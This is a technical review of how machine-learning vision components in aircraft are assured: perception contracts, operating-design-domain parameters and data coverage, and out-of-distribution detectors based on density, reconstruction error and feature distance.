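The controller of a landing aircraft often uses a position that a vision component has estimated from the image, rather than the image itself. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced perception contracts, which set bounds on the error of this estimate without describing the images.

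Let x be the true state of the aircraft, e the environment (such as the light), and o(x, e) the vision component's estimate. A contract M gives a set of acceptable estimates M(x) for each true state. It has to meet two conditions:

- o(x, e) lies in M(x) for every relevant state x and every environment e in a stated range E.
- The aircraft remains safe as long as every estimate lies in M(x), even if the errors within that set are the worst possible.

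If both hold, the aircraft is safe throughout E. Enlarging M(x) makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learned contracts for an aircraft landing on a runway and for a drone flying through a series of gates. They sampled states and environments and ran the actual vision software on the resulting images. They then fitted M(x) as a ball large enough to contain a chosen share of the software's estimates. When a contract was too loose to prove safety, their algorithm removed environments in which the software performed badly and fitted the contract again. They also simulated flights inside and outside the remaining environments.

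| | Aircraft landing | Drone through gates |
|---|---|---|
| Source of images | Rendered simulation | Radiance field of a laboratory |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Ambient light, fog |
| Sampled estimates within the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights that met the safety requirement in the remaining environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
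| Flights that broke it in other environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The method found a problem that would have been hard to guess. When ambient light was nearly normal, glare from the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the software to find its markings. In dimmer light, the sun at the same angles helped. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle would not have described this interaction.

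The contracts are not a full proof of safety, because the first condition requires every estimate to lie within the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside it, or roughly 14 per flight. All 30 flights still met the safety requirement, so isolated violations seem to do little harm, but this evidence comes from a small number of simulations.

The percentages also depend on how the samples are drawn, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. Li and colleagues warn that their guarantees make sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in operation. In each case study, "every environment" means every setting of just two numbers, with the rest of the simulated scene fixed. A contract removes the need to describe the images, but whoever chooses E must still know what can change them.

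Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extended the method from staying within safe limits to returning to the planned path. They use a Lyapunov function, a measure of the aircraft's deviation that must keep decreasing until the deviation is small. They tested the method in a rendered simulation and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with different amounts of light and snow. In both cases they found a range of conditions in which the contract shows that the landing system corrects its errors. Satellite imagery brings the test closer to a real airport, but the test still represents the environment with two chosen parameters.

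A fixed contract cannot adapt when the real environment falls outside E. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) proposes a controller that estimates the uncertainty of its vision component during operation and adjusts its safety limits when the images differ from the training data. This reduces the need to anticipate every environment, but it works only if the estimated uncertainty rises when an image is unfamiliar.

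## Can the set be described by listing operating conditions?

A perception contract holds over a stated range of environments. Engineers usually define that range by setting limits on a few quantities recorded for each flight, such as altitude and time of day, rather than by describing the images. Cima and colleagues call these quantities explicit operating parameters. They include image quality metrics, which software calculates from the image itself.

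| Parameter | Definition | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Height above the ground or above sea level | Altimeter |
| Location | Latitude and longitude | Satellite navigation |
| Time of day | Clock time, or the height of the sun | Clock and location |
| Weather | Visibility, cloud, rain, snow | Weather reports, the pilot |
| Brightness | Average over all pixels of the largest of the three colour values | Image |
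| Contrast | Standard deviation of the pixels' grey levels | Image |
| Entropy | How evenly the pixels are spread over the grey levels | Image |

Brightness and contrast reveal images that are too dark or too light, while high entropy suggests rich texture. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of pixels with grey level i, the usual formula for entropy is

H = −(p<sub>0</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>255</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>255</sub>)

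This gives 0 bits for a uniform tile and 8 bits for one that uses all 256 levels equally.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) divides the parameters into environmental, operational and system health groups. The health group covers wear and failed parts, so it would include the insect-smeared lens from the earlier example, but only if someone thought to list it.

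Correcting an image does not remove the need for these measures. Suppose a very dark tile uses only grey levels 0 to 15. Multiplying every value by 16 gives it normal brightness, but it still has only 16 distinct levels, so its entropy cannot exceed 4 bits. Cima and colleagues warn that normalising an image in this way only moves the abnormality to another parameter, perhaps one that nobody is tracking.

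The three measures also do not depend on where the pixels are. Shuffling a photograph's pixels at random turns it into noise but leaves its brightness, contrast and entropy unchanged. Cima and colleagues suggest further measures based on how often each pair of grey levels occurs in nearby pixels, which would detect the shuffling. They also recommend measuring parts of the image separately. A camera partly blinded by the sun may record a normal average brightness even though no aircraft would be visible in one area of the image.

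### A test that works in one direction

Let π stand for the procedure that turns an image into its list of parameters, by calculation or by reading the aircraft's instruments when the camera takes the picture. Cima and colleagues base their reasoning on the following implication for a collection of images D:

D drawn correctly ⇒ π(D) distributed correctly

"Drawn correctly" means the images are independent samples from the intended distribution, so if the parameters have the wrong distribution, the images do too.

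Suppose a system should work equally often at all times between 9:00 and 17:00. Of 1,000 independently drawn images, about 375 should then come from before noon, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 45. If 700 come from before noon, the collection doesn't match the intended distribution, and we can tell this without looking at the images. A single image has no distribution, so a check on it can only show whether each value, such as the time of day, lies within its permitted range.

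The converse does not hold, because π discards nearly everything in the image. Ten parameters with 100 distinguishable values each allow 10<sup>20</sup> lists. Guth and colleagues estimated that there are about 10<sup>5,180</sup> typical photographs of only 64 × 64 grey pixels, an average of 10<sup>5,160</sup> for every list. A correct distribution of parameters therefore barely constrains which of those photographs are in the collection.

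Cima and colleagues write that how far one can trust the reverse implication depends on how much of the image the parameters capture. They expect a rich enough list to catch a fair share of unfamiliar images, but note that people choose the parameters, that their biases affect the choice, and that they can handle only a few. They also discuss networks that learn their own short description of an image. These descriptions avoid some of this bias but are harder to interpret.

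### A helicopter that passes every check

An aircraft using the Swiss aircraft-detection system could be flying 3,000 feet above the ground at a bank angle of 5 degrees, at 11:00 on a clear July morning. Its camera could record a helicopter carrying an injured cow down from an alpine pasture in a sling.

In an image of a cow hanging from a helicopter by a cable, altitude, bank angle, time and weather can all be within their limits. Even if the helicopter, cable and cow completely filled a rectangle 30 pixels wide and 90 high and were 100 levels darker than the sky, they would lower the average brightness of a 512 × 512 tile by only about one level. Contrast and entropy would also stay within reasonable limits. Measuring small parts of the tile would reveal a dark object, but it would also do so for an ordinary helicopter.

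The network may still recognise the helicopter. But if the training and test data contain no helicopters with hanging loads, the developers have no measured error rate for them. The network might include the cow in the helicopter's bounding box, which would make the helicopter appear larger and could distort the estimated distance.

This image is therefore a novelty. Adding a parameter for hanging loads would make it an outlier. However, the camera aircraft has no instrument that measures what another aircraft is carrying. Only the image shows the load, so checking the new parameter would require a second vision system, which would have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs.

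The limits can also be too narrow. Kaakai and colleagues describe a learned component for take-off that is limited to speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the component might encounter speeds up to Mach 0.5 in service. This mistake involves only two parameters, both of which aircraft have measured for decades.

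### From an approach path to an image

Cappi and colleagues show what happens when engineers carry such a list down to the level of images. Their system finds a runway in the picture so that later stages can calculate the aircraft's position. They start with what they call a generic landing approach cone, which consists of all combinations of six pose parameters within these ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
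|---|---|
| Distance along the ground to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

At 3 nautical miles, these angles allow heights of about 213 to 369 metres above the aiming point and positions up to 389 metres to either side. At the near end, the heights range from 6 to 10 metres.

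Cappi and colleagues then add three restrictions. The runway must have the pattern of stripes that pilots call the piano, the aircraft must be in the approach cone of only one runway, and the whole runway must be visible. The visibility condition removes part of the cone. The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) away from it has passed the start and cannot have the whole runway in view.

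Cappi and colleagues also limited the operational design domain to clear daylight because Google Earth offered little else. They later added a flight simulator that removed the need for this limit. Narrowing the domain to match the data is legitimate as long as the finished system stays switched off in all other conditions, but it means the available data partly determined which conditions were listed.

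The next step is to translate the conditions into properties of the image. For geometry this is straightforward, since standard projection formulas show where the runway can appear for each pose. For everything else, Cappi and colleagues ask experts to sort visible features by their role:

- Primary features are necessary to recognise a runway, such as its four-sided shape, its clear boundary and its main markings.
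- Secondary features support the decision but may be absent, such as a control tower, taxiways or tyre marks.
- Tertiary features should make no difference, such as nearby mountains or the colour of the surrounding grass.
- Quaternary features count against a runway, such as cars or a central road divider, which suggest a motorway.

The sorting depends on distance. A 45-metre-wide runway, seen from 3 nautical miles with the camera settings of LARD 2.0, is about 7 pixels across, and each stripe of the piano covers about a third of a pixel. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that when the markings are invisible, the primary features may not be enough to tell a runway from a stretch of motorway. Features like these are also much harder to verify automatically than altitude.

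Checking the parameters can still find serious faults. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compared the training images for a runway detector with the approach cone and found that only 7,868 of 12,212 (about 64 per cent) lay inside it. The researchers removed the rest before training. Cappi and colleagues had plotted the aircraft positions in their own training set and found that they spanned the whole cone, but a dataset can do that and still contain many points outside it.

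Cappi and colleagues also compared the training and test images by the position, shape and size of the runway in the picture. The distributions were similar, although the runway appeared large in few images, which could affect performance close to landing. The comparison assumed that the test set faithfully represents the operating conditions. Agreement between the two sets is weak evidence for that assumption, because the comparison would not reveal a fault that both sets share. The real photographs in the test set differed somewhat, with runways more often towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits. Cappi and colleagues leave the question of whether synthetic images represent real ones to future work.

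### What EASA asks for

Cappi and colleagues take two data requirements, completeness and representativeness, from the emerging aviation standards. Completeness is the extent to which a dataset covers the operational design domain according to stated criteria. A dataset is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter has the specified distribution.

Matching the distribution of each parameter separately can leave large gaps in a dataset. Suppose half of the flights should be in summer and half in winter, and half over the Alps and half over the lowlands. A dataset with 500 summer images of the Alps and 500 winter images of the lowlands matches both distributions but contains no winter images of the Alps.

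Data-management provision DM-08 in EASA's 2024 concept paper calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness, as quoted in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into small boxes to see how densely the data fill it. But Stefani and colleagues point out that EASA does not say how to demonstrate the necessary level of completeness and representativeness.

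EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a two-year research project on approving machine learning, proposes a grid for selecting methods to assess completeness and representativeness. A developer still has to choose the parameters, the size of the boxes and how much data is enough for each box.

The rules were still unfinished in autumn 2026. EASA states that the 2024 concept paper is not definitive guidance, although the agency can apply it to individual certification projects. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August on the proposed third issue, which extends the guidance to advanced automation.

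The formal regulatory proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Matt Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), which will adapt the standards to individual areas of aviation.

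### Counting the combinations

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a way to make "coverage of the whole ODD" measurable. They divide the range of every parameter into intervals and form all combinations of the intervals. After removing combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, they check whether the data contain at least one example of each that remains:

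coverage = covered combinations / required combinations

The dataset is complete only when this ratio equals 1.

They tested the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It uses no camera. Five variables describe its situation, with the following numbers of intervals:

| Variable | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals used |
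|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |

The full table has 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced this to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice, which mainly stops the system from changing its advice too often.

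They then used the physics of the encounter to remove more combinations. A near collision means a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. If τ is the time to closest approach in seconds, the largest relative altitude, in feet, from which one could still occur is

h<sub>max</sub>(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × τ/60)

With 6 seconds left, for example, an aircraft more than 420 feet above or below the other cannot close the gap in time. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range matters. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, 60.2 per cent fewer than before.

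Their existing simulation data contained 1.97 million recorded states but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62 per cent. Before the physical constraints were applied, the same data covered 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, so the constraints excluded more than two-thirds of the covered combinations. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but nobody could have inferred it from the number of recorded states alone.

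The most useful result is the list of the 74,415 missing combinations. Each one specifies a relative altitude, a vertical speed and a time, so engineers can simulate it, add the output to the data and repeat the check until no gaps remain.

Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which assumes that the aircraft closes the gap at its maximum vertical speed, but less so for aircraft that are moving apart. An aircraft slightly below another and slowly descending could still climb into the other's path if the system wrongly told it to, and testing should reveal that kind of error. The 60 per cent figure also applies only after assuming level flight, which leaves out every encounter with a climbing or descending intruder.

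Even full coverage would not prove that the system is safe, because a single example covers a combination whether or not the network gives the right advice there. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient. They add that evenly covered inputs may be unevenly spread in the network's internal representation, where two quite different situations may lie close together.

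### Why five numbers are easier than an image

For VerticalCAS, the listed parameters are also the variables the system uses to choose its advice. If the list keeps all five, π discards nothing, and a correct distribution of parameters implies a correct distribution of inputs. Fixing or ignoring variables weakens this conclusion, but the loss is easy to identify because the missing variables have names.

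The situations within each combination of intervals are also numerically similar, differing by at most 30 feet in relative altitude, 200 feet per minute in vertical speed and one second in time. But a combination of operating conditions for a camera can include images of a town, a lake and a pine forest, all taken from the same height at the same hour.

Physics also provides exact limits on which encounters matter. No comparable formula determines which arrangements of clouds, roofs and shadows are possible or irrelevant. Engineers can fill a gap in VerticalCAS by entering a few numbers into a simulation, but to fill a gap in a set of images they need a photograph or a renderer, and renderers have shortcomings.

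The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does for any covering. Dividing each of the six parameters of the approach cone into ten intervals gives a million combinations. The 7,868 training images inside the cone could cover at most 0.8 per cent of them, and a combination would count as covered even if its only image showed one airport on one clear day.

Stefani and colleagues suggest keeping larger problems manageable by grouping related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They did not need to do this for VerticalCAS and have not yet demonstrated the method on a problem with many parameters. Grouping could also hide a difference that affects the network's output, such as that between light snow and heavy rain.

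### The network's own domain

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) makes a more basic objection, that relying too heavily on the human description of a domain leads to false confidence and missed safety problems. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and signs, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may respond to quite different features. Fog and rain are difficult for people, for example, but the network may do worse in other conditions, and nobody will test those if they look easy.

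In one of their examples, an object detector labelled a painting on a building as a bus. Cima and colleagues describe a similar error in aviation, where a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a part shaped like a traffic cone. A list of altitudes, times and weather conditions would not have predicted this mistake, and neither would brightness or contrast.

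Ryan and McDermid propose starting with the human description, training the network, and then examining it to find where it works. Engineers would compare the two domains and try to manage any gaps elsewhere in the system, such as with a better detector for unfamiliar inputs. They would retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it, because retraining may change the network's domain and force them to repeat the safety analysis.

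They say they are unsure how feasible this is. Translating a network's internal features into terms a safety engineer can use is itself a substantial problem. The perception contracts for landing aircraft did something similar on a small scale when they revealed the problem with sun glare, but those researchers varied only two conditions and could measure the error in each simulated image.

The standard practice of listing operating conditions also defines what a network is supposed to handle. Someone has to decide this before collecting any data, and examining the network can only show what it is able to handle. Pilots also need limits that they can understand and instruments can check, such as a minimum altitude, and a list can provide them. A list can also exclude night flying or snow altogether, so that the network's behaviour in those conditions matters much less.

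Examining the network also has a coverage problem, because engineers must choose which images to try. They may miss whatever their description of the domain leaves out if they use only images that fit it, but searching all possible pixel arrays will turn up many failures on patterns that no camera will ever record.

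## Can a detector be learned from the images alone?

A list of operating conditions omits any condition that nobody thought of. The alternative is to have a detector learn from the images which ones are familiar. The detector scores each image and flags it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold without any unfamiliar images, for example by choosing a value that lets 95 per cent of familiar images pass. The usual scores are the image's probability density, the error an autoencoder makes in reproducing it, and its distance from the training images in a neural network's feature space.

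Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the detector ranks the two kinds of image the wrong way round.

### Density thresholds and the likelihood paradox

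A generative model trained on photographs can estimate the probability density p(x) at any image x. A density detector flags x if p(x) is below a threshold λ, assuming that unfamiliar images lie where familiar ones are sparse. Christopher Bishop proposed the idea in 1994. By 2018 neural networks could estimate densities well enough to generate convincing pictures, and many researchers expected the method to work.

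Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a density learned from images alone can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained a normalising flow, a reversible network that turns images into Gaussian noise and computes the exact density it assigns to each image, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared new CIFAR-10 photographs with unfamiliar images, which were house numbers from a collection called SVHN. The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each number that encodes it, so the model gave a typical house number about 10<sup>994</sup> times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

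A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other types of generative model had the same fault, and averaging five flows did not help. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour had the highest densities, and reducing the contrast of any image raised its density.

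Nalisnick and colleagues traced this to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For a simplified flow, they derived an approximate formula for the difference in average log density:

log density of SVHN − log density of CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3 a<sub>1</sub>² + 6.5 a<sub>2</sub>² + 14.5 a<sub>3</sub>²) / (2σ²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance for the three colour channels, σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise, and the a's depend on the network's weights. Because the a's are squared, the result can't be negative, whatever the weights are. The approximation is crude, but it agrees with the experiments.

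*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels are related, and that these relations are much the same in all kinds of pictures. A smooth image fits them well whatever it shows.

### The densest image is not a typical one

Suppose that each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 × 512 colour tile varies independently around mid-grey with the same Gaussian distribution, and measure distance in standard deviations. Probability density is highest at the centre, which is a plain grey tile. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 786,432 squares that average 1, so samples lie about √786,432, or 887, standard deviations away. Practically all of them are between 884 and 890. The density at the grey tile is more than 10<sup>170,000</sup> times the density at a typical sample,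 but nobody drawing samples would ever get a tile close to it.

The chance of a sample landing in a region is the region's density times its volume. Compared with distance 887, the density halfway to the centre is about 10<sup>128,000</sup> times higher, but a shell of the same relative thickness has about 10<sup>237,000</sup> times less volume. A sample is therefore about 10<sup>109,000</sup> times less likely to land there.

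This suggests rejecting images whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. The typicality test accepts an image x only if

| H + log p(x) | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, the average value of −log p(x) over familiar images, and ε is a tolerance. The test correctly rejects the plain grey tile. But every point at distance 887 has the same density, including an aerial photograph with its contrast adjusted to put it there, and the test would accept that photograph as a typical sample of noise. Real photographs add another difficulty. Their densities differ enormously, as Guth and colleagues found, so ε would have to be very large.

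### Combining density with dimension

The Gaussian example shows that a dense region can have negligible probability, but it does not explain why a trained model would have such a region around images of house numbers. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that this can happen when the unfamiliar images have a lower intrinsic dimension than the familiar ones.

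Their example is a three-dimensional model that puts nearly all its probability in a flat disc and a small share δ in a distant needle. The disc has width σ in two directions and thickness ε in the third. The needle has length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two, so it has much less volume. The needle's centre is denser than the disc's whenever ε < σδ. For example, if σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the needle's centre is ten times as dense as the disc's, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

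Kamkari and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. Their test flags an image if either its density or the model's local intrinsic dimension around it is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the independent directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. They choose the cut-off for a noticeable change so that the estimates for training images match those from local PCA. They use a related method for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

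The table gives the AUROC for density alone and for the two-threshold test.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Flow, density | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, density | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
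| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on digits and house numbers is strong evidence for the explanation, since the second threshold uses only the same trained model. The results for faces are much weaker. The figures are also somewhat better than an engineer could expect in practice. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false alarm rate, and the calculation uses the pair that catches the most unfamiliar images. An engineer without those images could not identify that pair.

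The images in these experiments were at most 32 pixels square. Kamkari and colleagues also note that their dimension estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established methods, although the test only needs the estimates to be in the right order. They advise further evaluation before anyone relies on the test alone.

An aircraft's camera would pose a problem that these collections do not, because many of its ordinary tiles show clear sky, which is simple, dense and low-dimensional. A dimension threshold low enough to accept the sky may also accept the featureless grey of a fogged lens.

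### Is the model at fault?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to errors in the estimated density. If no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every SVHN image, and any model that gives a high density there is wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this simply with a single Gaussian that, when fitted to some data, peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data.

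Kamkari and colleagues agree that the high-density regions contain hardly any probability, but they dispute that poor fit is the cause. Their flow trained on clothing gave lower densities to pictures it had generated than to handwritten digits. A model's density is by definition correct for its own samples, so a mismatch with real photographs cannot explain that result.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The needle is an error, because real clothing never looks like a digit, but training barely corrects it. Training raises the average log density of the training images, and diverting a share δ of the probability to a needle lowers that average by only about δ. A needle with a millionth of the probability therefore lowers the average by about a millionth, however dense the needle is. So a model can fit its training data extremely well and still be useless as a detector.

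Density models are improving. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Guth and colleagues so that one model can compute densities for images degraded in many different ways. The model is used to restore damaged images, not to detect unfamiliar ones. Such progress could eventually solve the detection problem only if a perfect density would be enough.

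### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not. An image file is only one way of recording a scene, and an invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information. Whether a scene is abnormal should not depend on the file format. But density does depend on it, because density is probability per unit volume and a change of coordinates stretches some volumes more than others. If z = f(x) is the new description of x, then

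p<sub>Z</sub>(f(x)) = p<sub>X</sub>(x) / |det J<sub>f</sub>(x)|

where J<sub>f</sub>(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant says how much f stretches volume near x. In one dimension it is simply the size of the slope of f.

Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so bright values are more common than dark ones. The table compares a dark value with a bright one in three coordinate systems.

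| Coordinate | Density formula | At x = 0.1 | At x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 2x / 2x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 2x / 3x² = 2/(3x) | 6.67 | 0.74 |

A density threshold would reject the dark value in the first row, could not separate the two values in the second, and would reject the bright value in the third. Cameras and image formats routinely make such changes. The amount of light is roughly the stored pixel value raised to the power 2.2, and converting between them also reverses the ranking in this example.

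Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give the points of a distribution practically any continuous ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point without changing the overall distribution, so the typicality test can fail too. They also made an image of 15,625 pixels, almost all nearly black, with a few white ones that visibly stand out. The white pixels are rare, but their colours fall in such a narrow range that their density equals that of the black pixels. A density threshold therefore misses them and flags only some pixels of one particular dark grey.

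Density may still work in some coordinate systems, but a method that works owes some of its success to the choice of coordinates, and that choice should be justified. The argument also assumes that the density is above zero everywhere. Where the density is zero, it remains zero in any coordinates, so changing coordinates can reorder the plausible images but cannot make an impossible image possible. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no image in common. Le Lan and Dinh had already argued that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every array possible under both distributions. Since real cameras have sensor noise, the dispute matters for any detector that relies on a sharp boundary.

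One remedy is to divide p(x) by a second density that describes a background of abnormal images. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But choosing the background means guessing what the abnormal images will look like, and a poor guess can make detection much worse. When Kamkari and colleagues tested one such ratio after training on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting house numbers was only 0.299. With the two datasets swapped, its AUROC was 0.302, compared with 0.987 for density alone.

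### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If x′ is the rebuilt image, with N pixels and C colour channels, the score is the average squared error that Tu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications*, use to train their autoencoders:

error(x) = (1/(CN)) × ‖x′ − x‖²

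The method assumes that familiar images lie close to a low-dimensional surface and that the network has learned only that surface. The network's output should then differ from its input when the image is unfamiliar. The score does not depend on density, so it avoids the likelihood paradox, but both assumptions can fail.

The learned surface can include unrealistic images. An autoencoder with no nonlinear steps is equivalent to principal component analysis, so its surface is flat. Its error on a double exposure is therefore never greater than the larger of its errors on the two original photographs. A nonlinear network can bend its surface to avoid such images, but training does not encourage this, since it only rewards good copies of familiar images. An autoencoder may also copy a blank or blurred image well because such images contain little detail to reproduce.

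The set of images that an autoencoder rebuilds well can also leave out realistic ones. Grass and tree canopy vary in far more ways than a short list of numbers can record, so the autoencoder blurs an ordinary meadow. Suppose it rebuilds a tile of sky perfectly except for the helicopter and its hanging cow, which it omits. If they fill a rectangle of 30 by 90 pixels and differ from the sky by 100 grey levels, the average squared error is about 103. A meadow rebuilt with an error of about 10 levels at each pixel has about the same score. Omitting a one-pixel helicopter would add less than 0.04. Looking at the largest error in any part of the tile would help detect the cow, but a sharp roof edge rebuilt one pixel out of place also produces large local errors.

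Even a perfect copy of the surface can only show whether an image is near it. Tu and colleagues stress that images are spread unevenly over the surface, so a scene can lie on it where there is little training data.

Newer versions add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model and compare the result with the original. In tests by Kamkari and colleagues, a detector of this kind trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.876 for house numbers and 0.630 for faces. It did not learn from the familiar images alone, because it compared the pictures using a separate network trained to judge visual similarity. A normalised autoencoder, which also learns to rebuild its own generated images badly, had the best result for faces in the comparison, 0.887, but it produces poorer pictures.

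### Distances in a network's features

The network that does the main task already turns each image into a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers, called features, before giving its answer. A feature-distance detector checks whether a new image's features are close to those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much the training features vary in that direction:

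s(x) = −min<sub>c</sub> (e(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>) Σ<sup>−1</sup> (e(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

Here e(x) is the list of features, μ<sub>c</sub> is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary together. A low score means the image is far from every class. The method relies on unfamiliar images having unfamiliar features.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network has no reason to learn features its task does not need. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Cima and colleagues describe a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, which may be a similar failure.

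They also tested four larger networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. To estimate how well the networks' features could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images at best, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both. Even with unfamiliar examples, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not clearly separate the two on the harder collections, though a more flexible one might do better.

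A second problem is that only a few of the features help to recognise any particular kind of unfamiliar image, and the rest add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the choice did not transfer to other kinds of unfamiliar image. For one network, the 32 directions that best revealed new object classes made the detector worse at recognising close-up textures and photographs of wildlife.

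Many detectors use the network's confidence instead of its features, flagging an image when the highest class probability is low. This simple method remains competitive on difficult benchmarks, but it measures how unsure the network is about which known label to choose, not whether the image is familiar. It may therefore flag an ordinary image of a distant speck that could be a drone or a small aeroplane. It can also miss an unfamiliar object, since a classifier that knows only cars and trucks may be sure that a dog is a truck.

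According to Li and colleagues, larger models, more training data, ensembles and an extra class for unknown objects do not remove these problems. Large pretrained vision models should help in cases like the dogs, because they have learned many distinctions that the task does not need. But a richer set of features also contains more that are irrelevant to any given unfamiliar input. Distances between embeddings also need careful interpretation. Tu and colleagues point out that embeddings from CLIP, a widely used pretrained model, lie in a narrow cone, so even those of unrelated images can point in similar directions.

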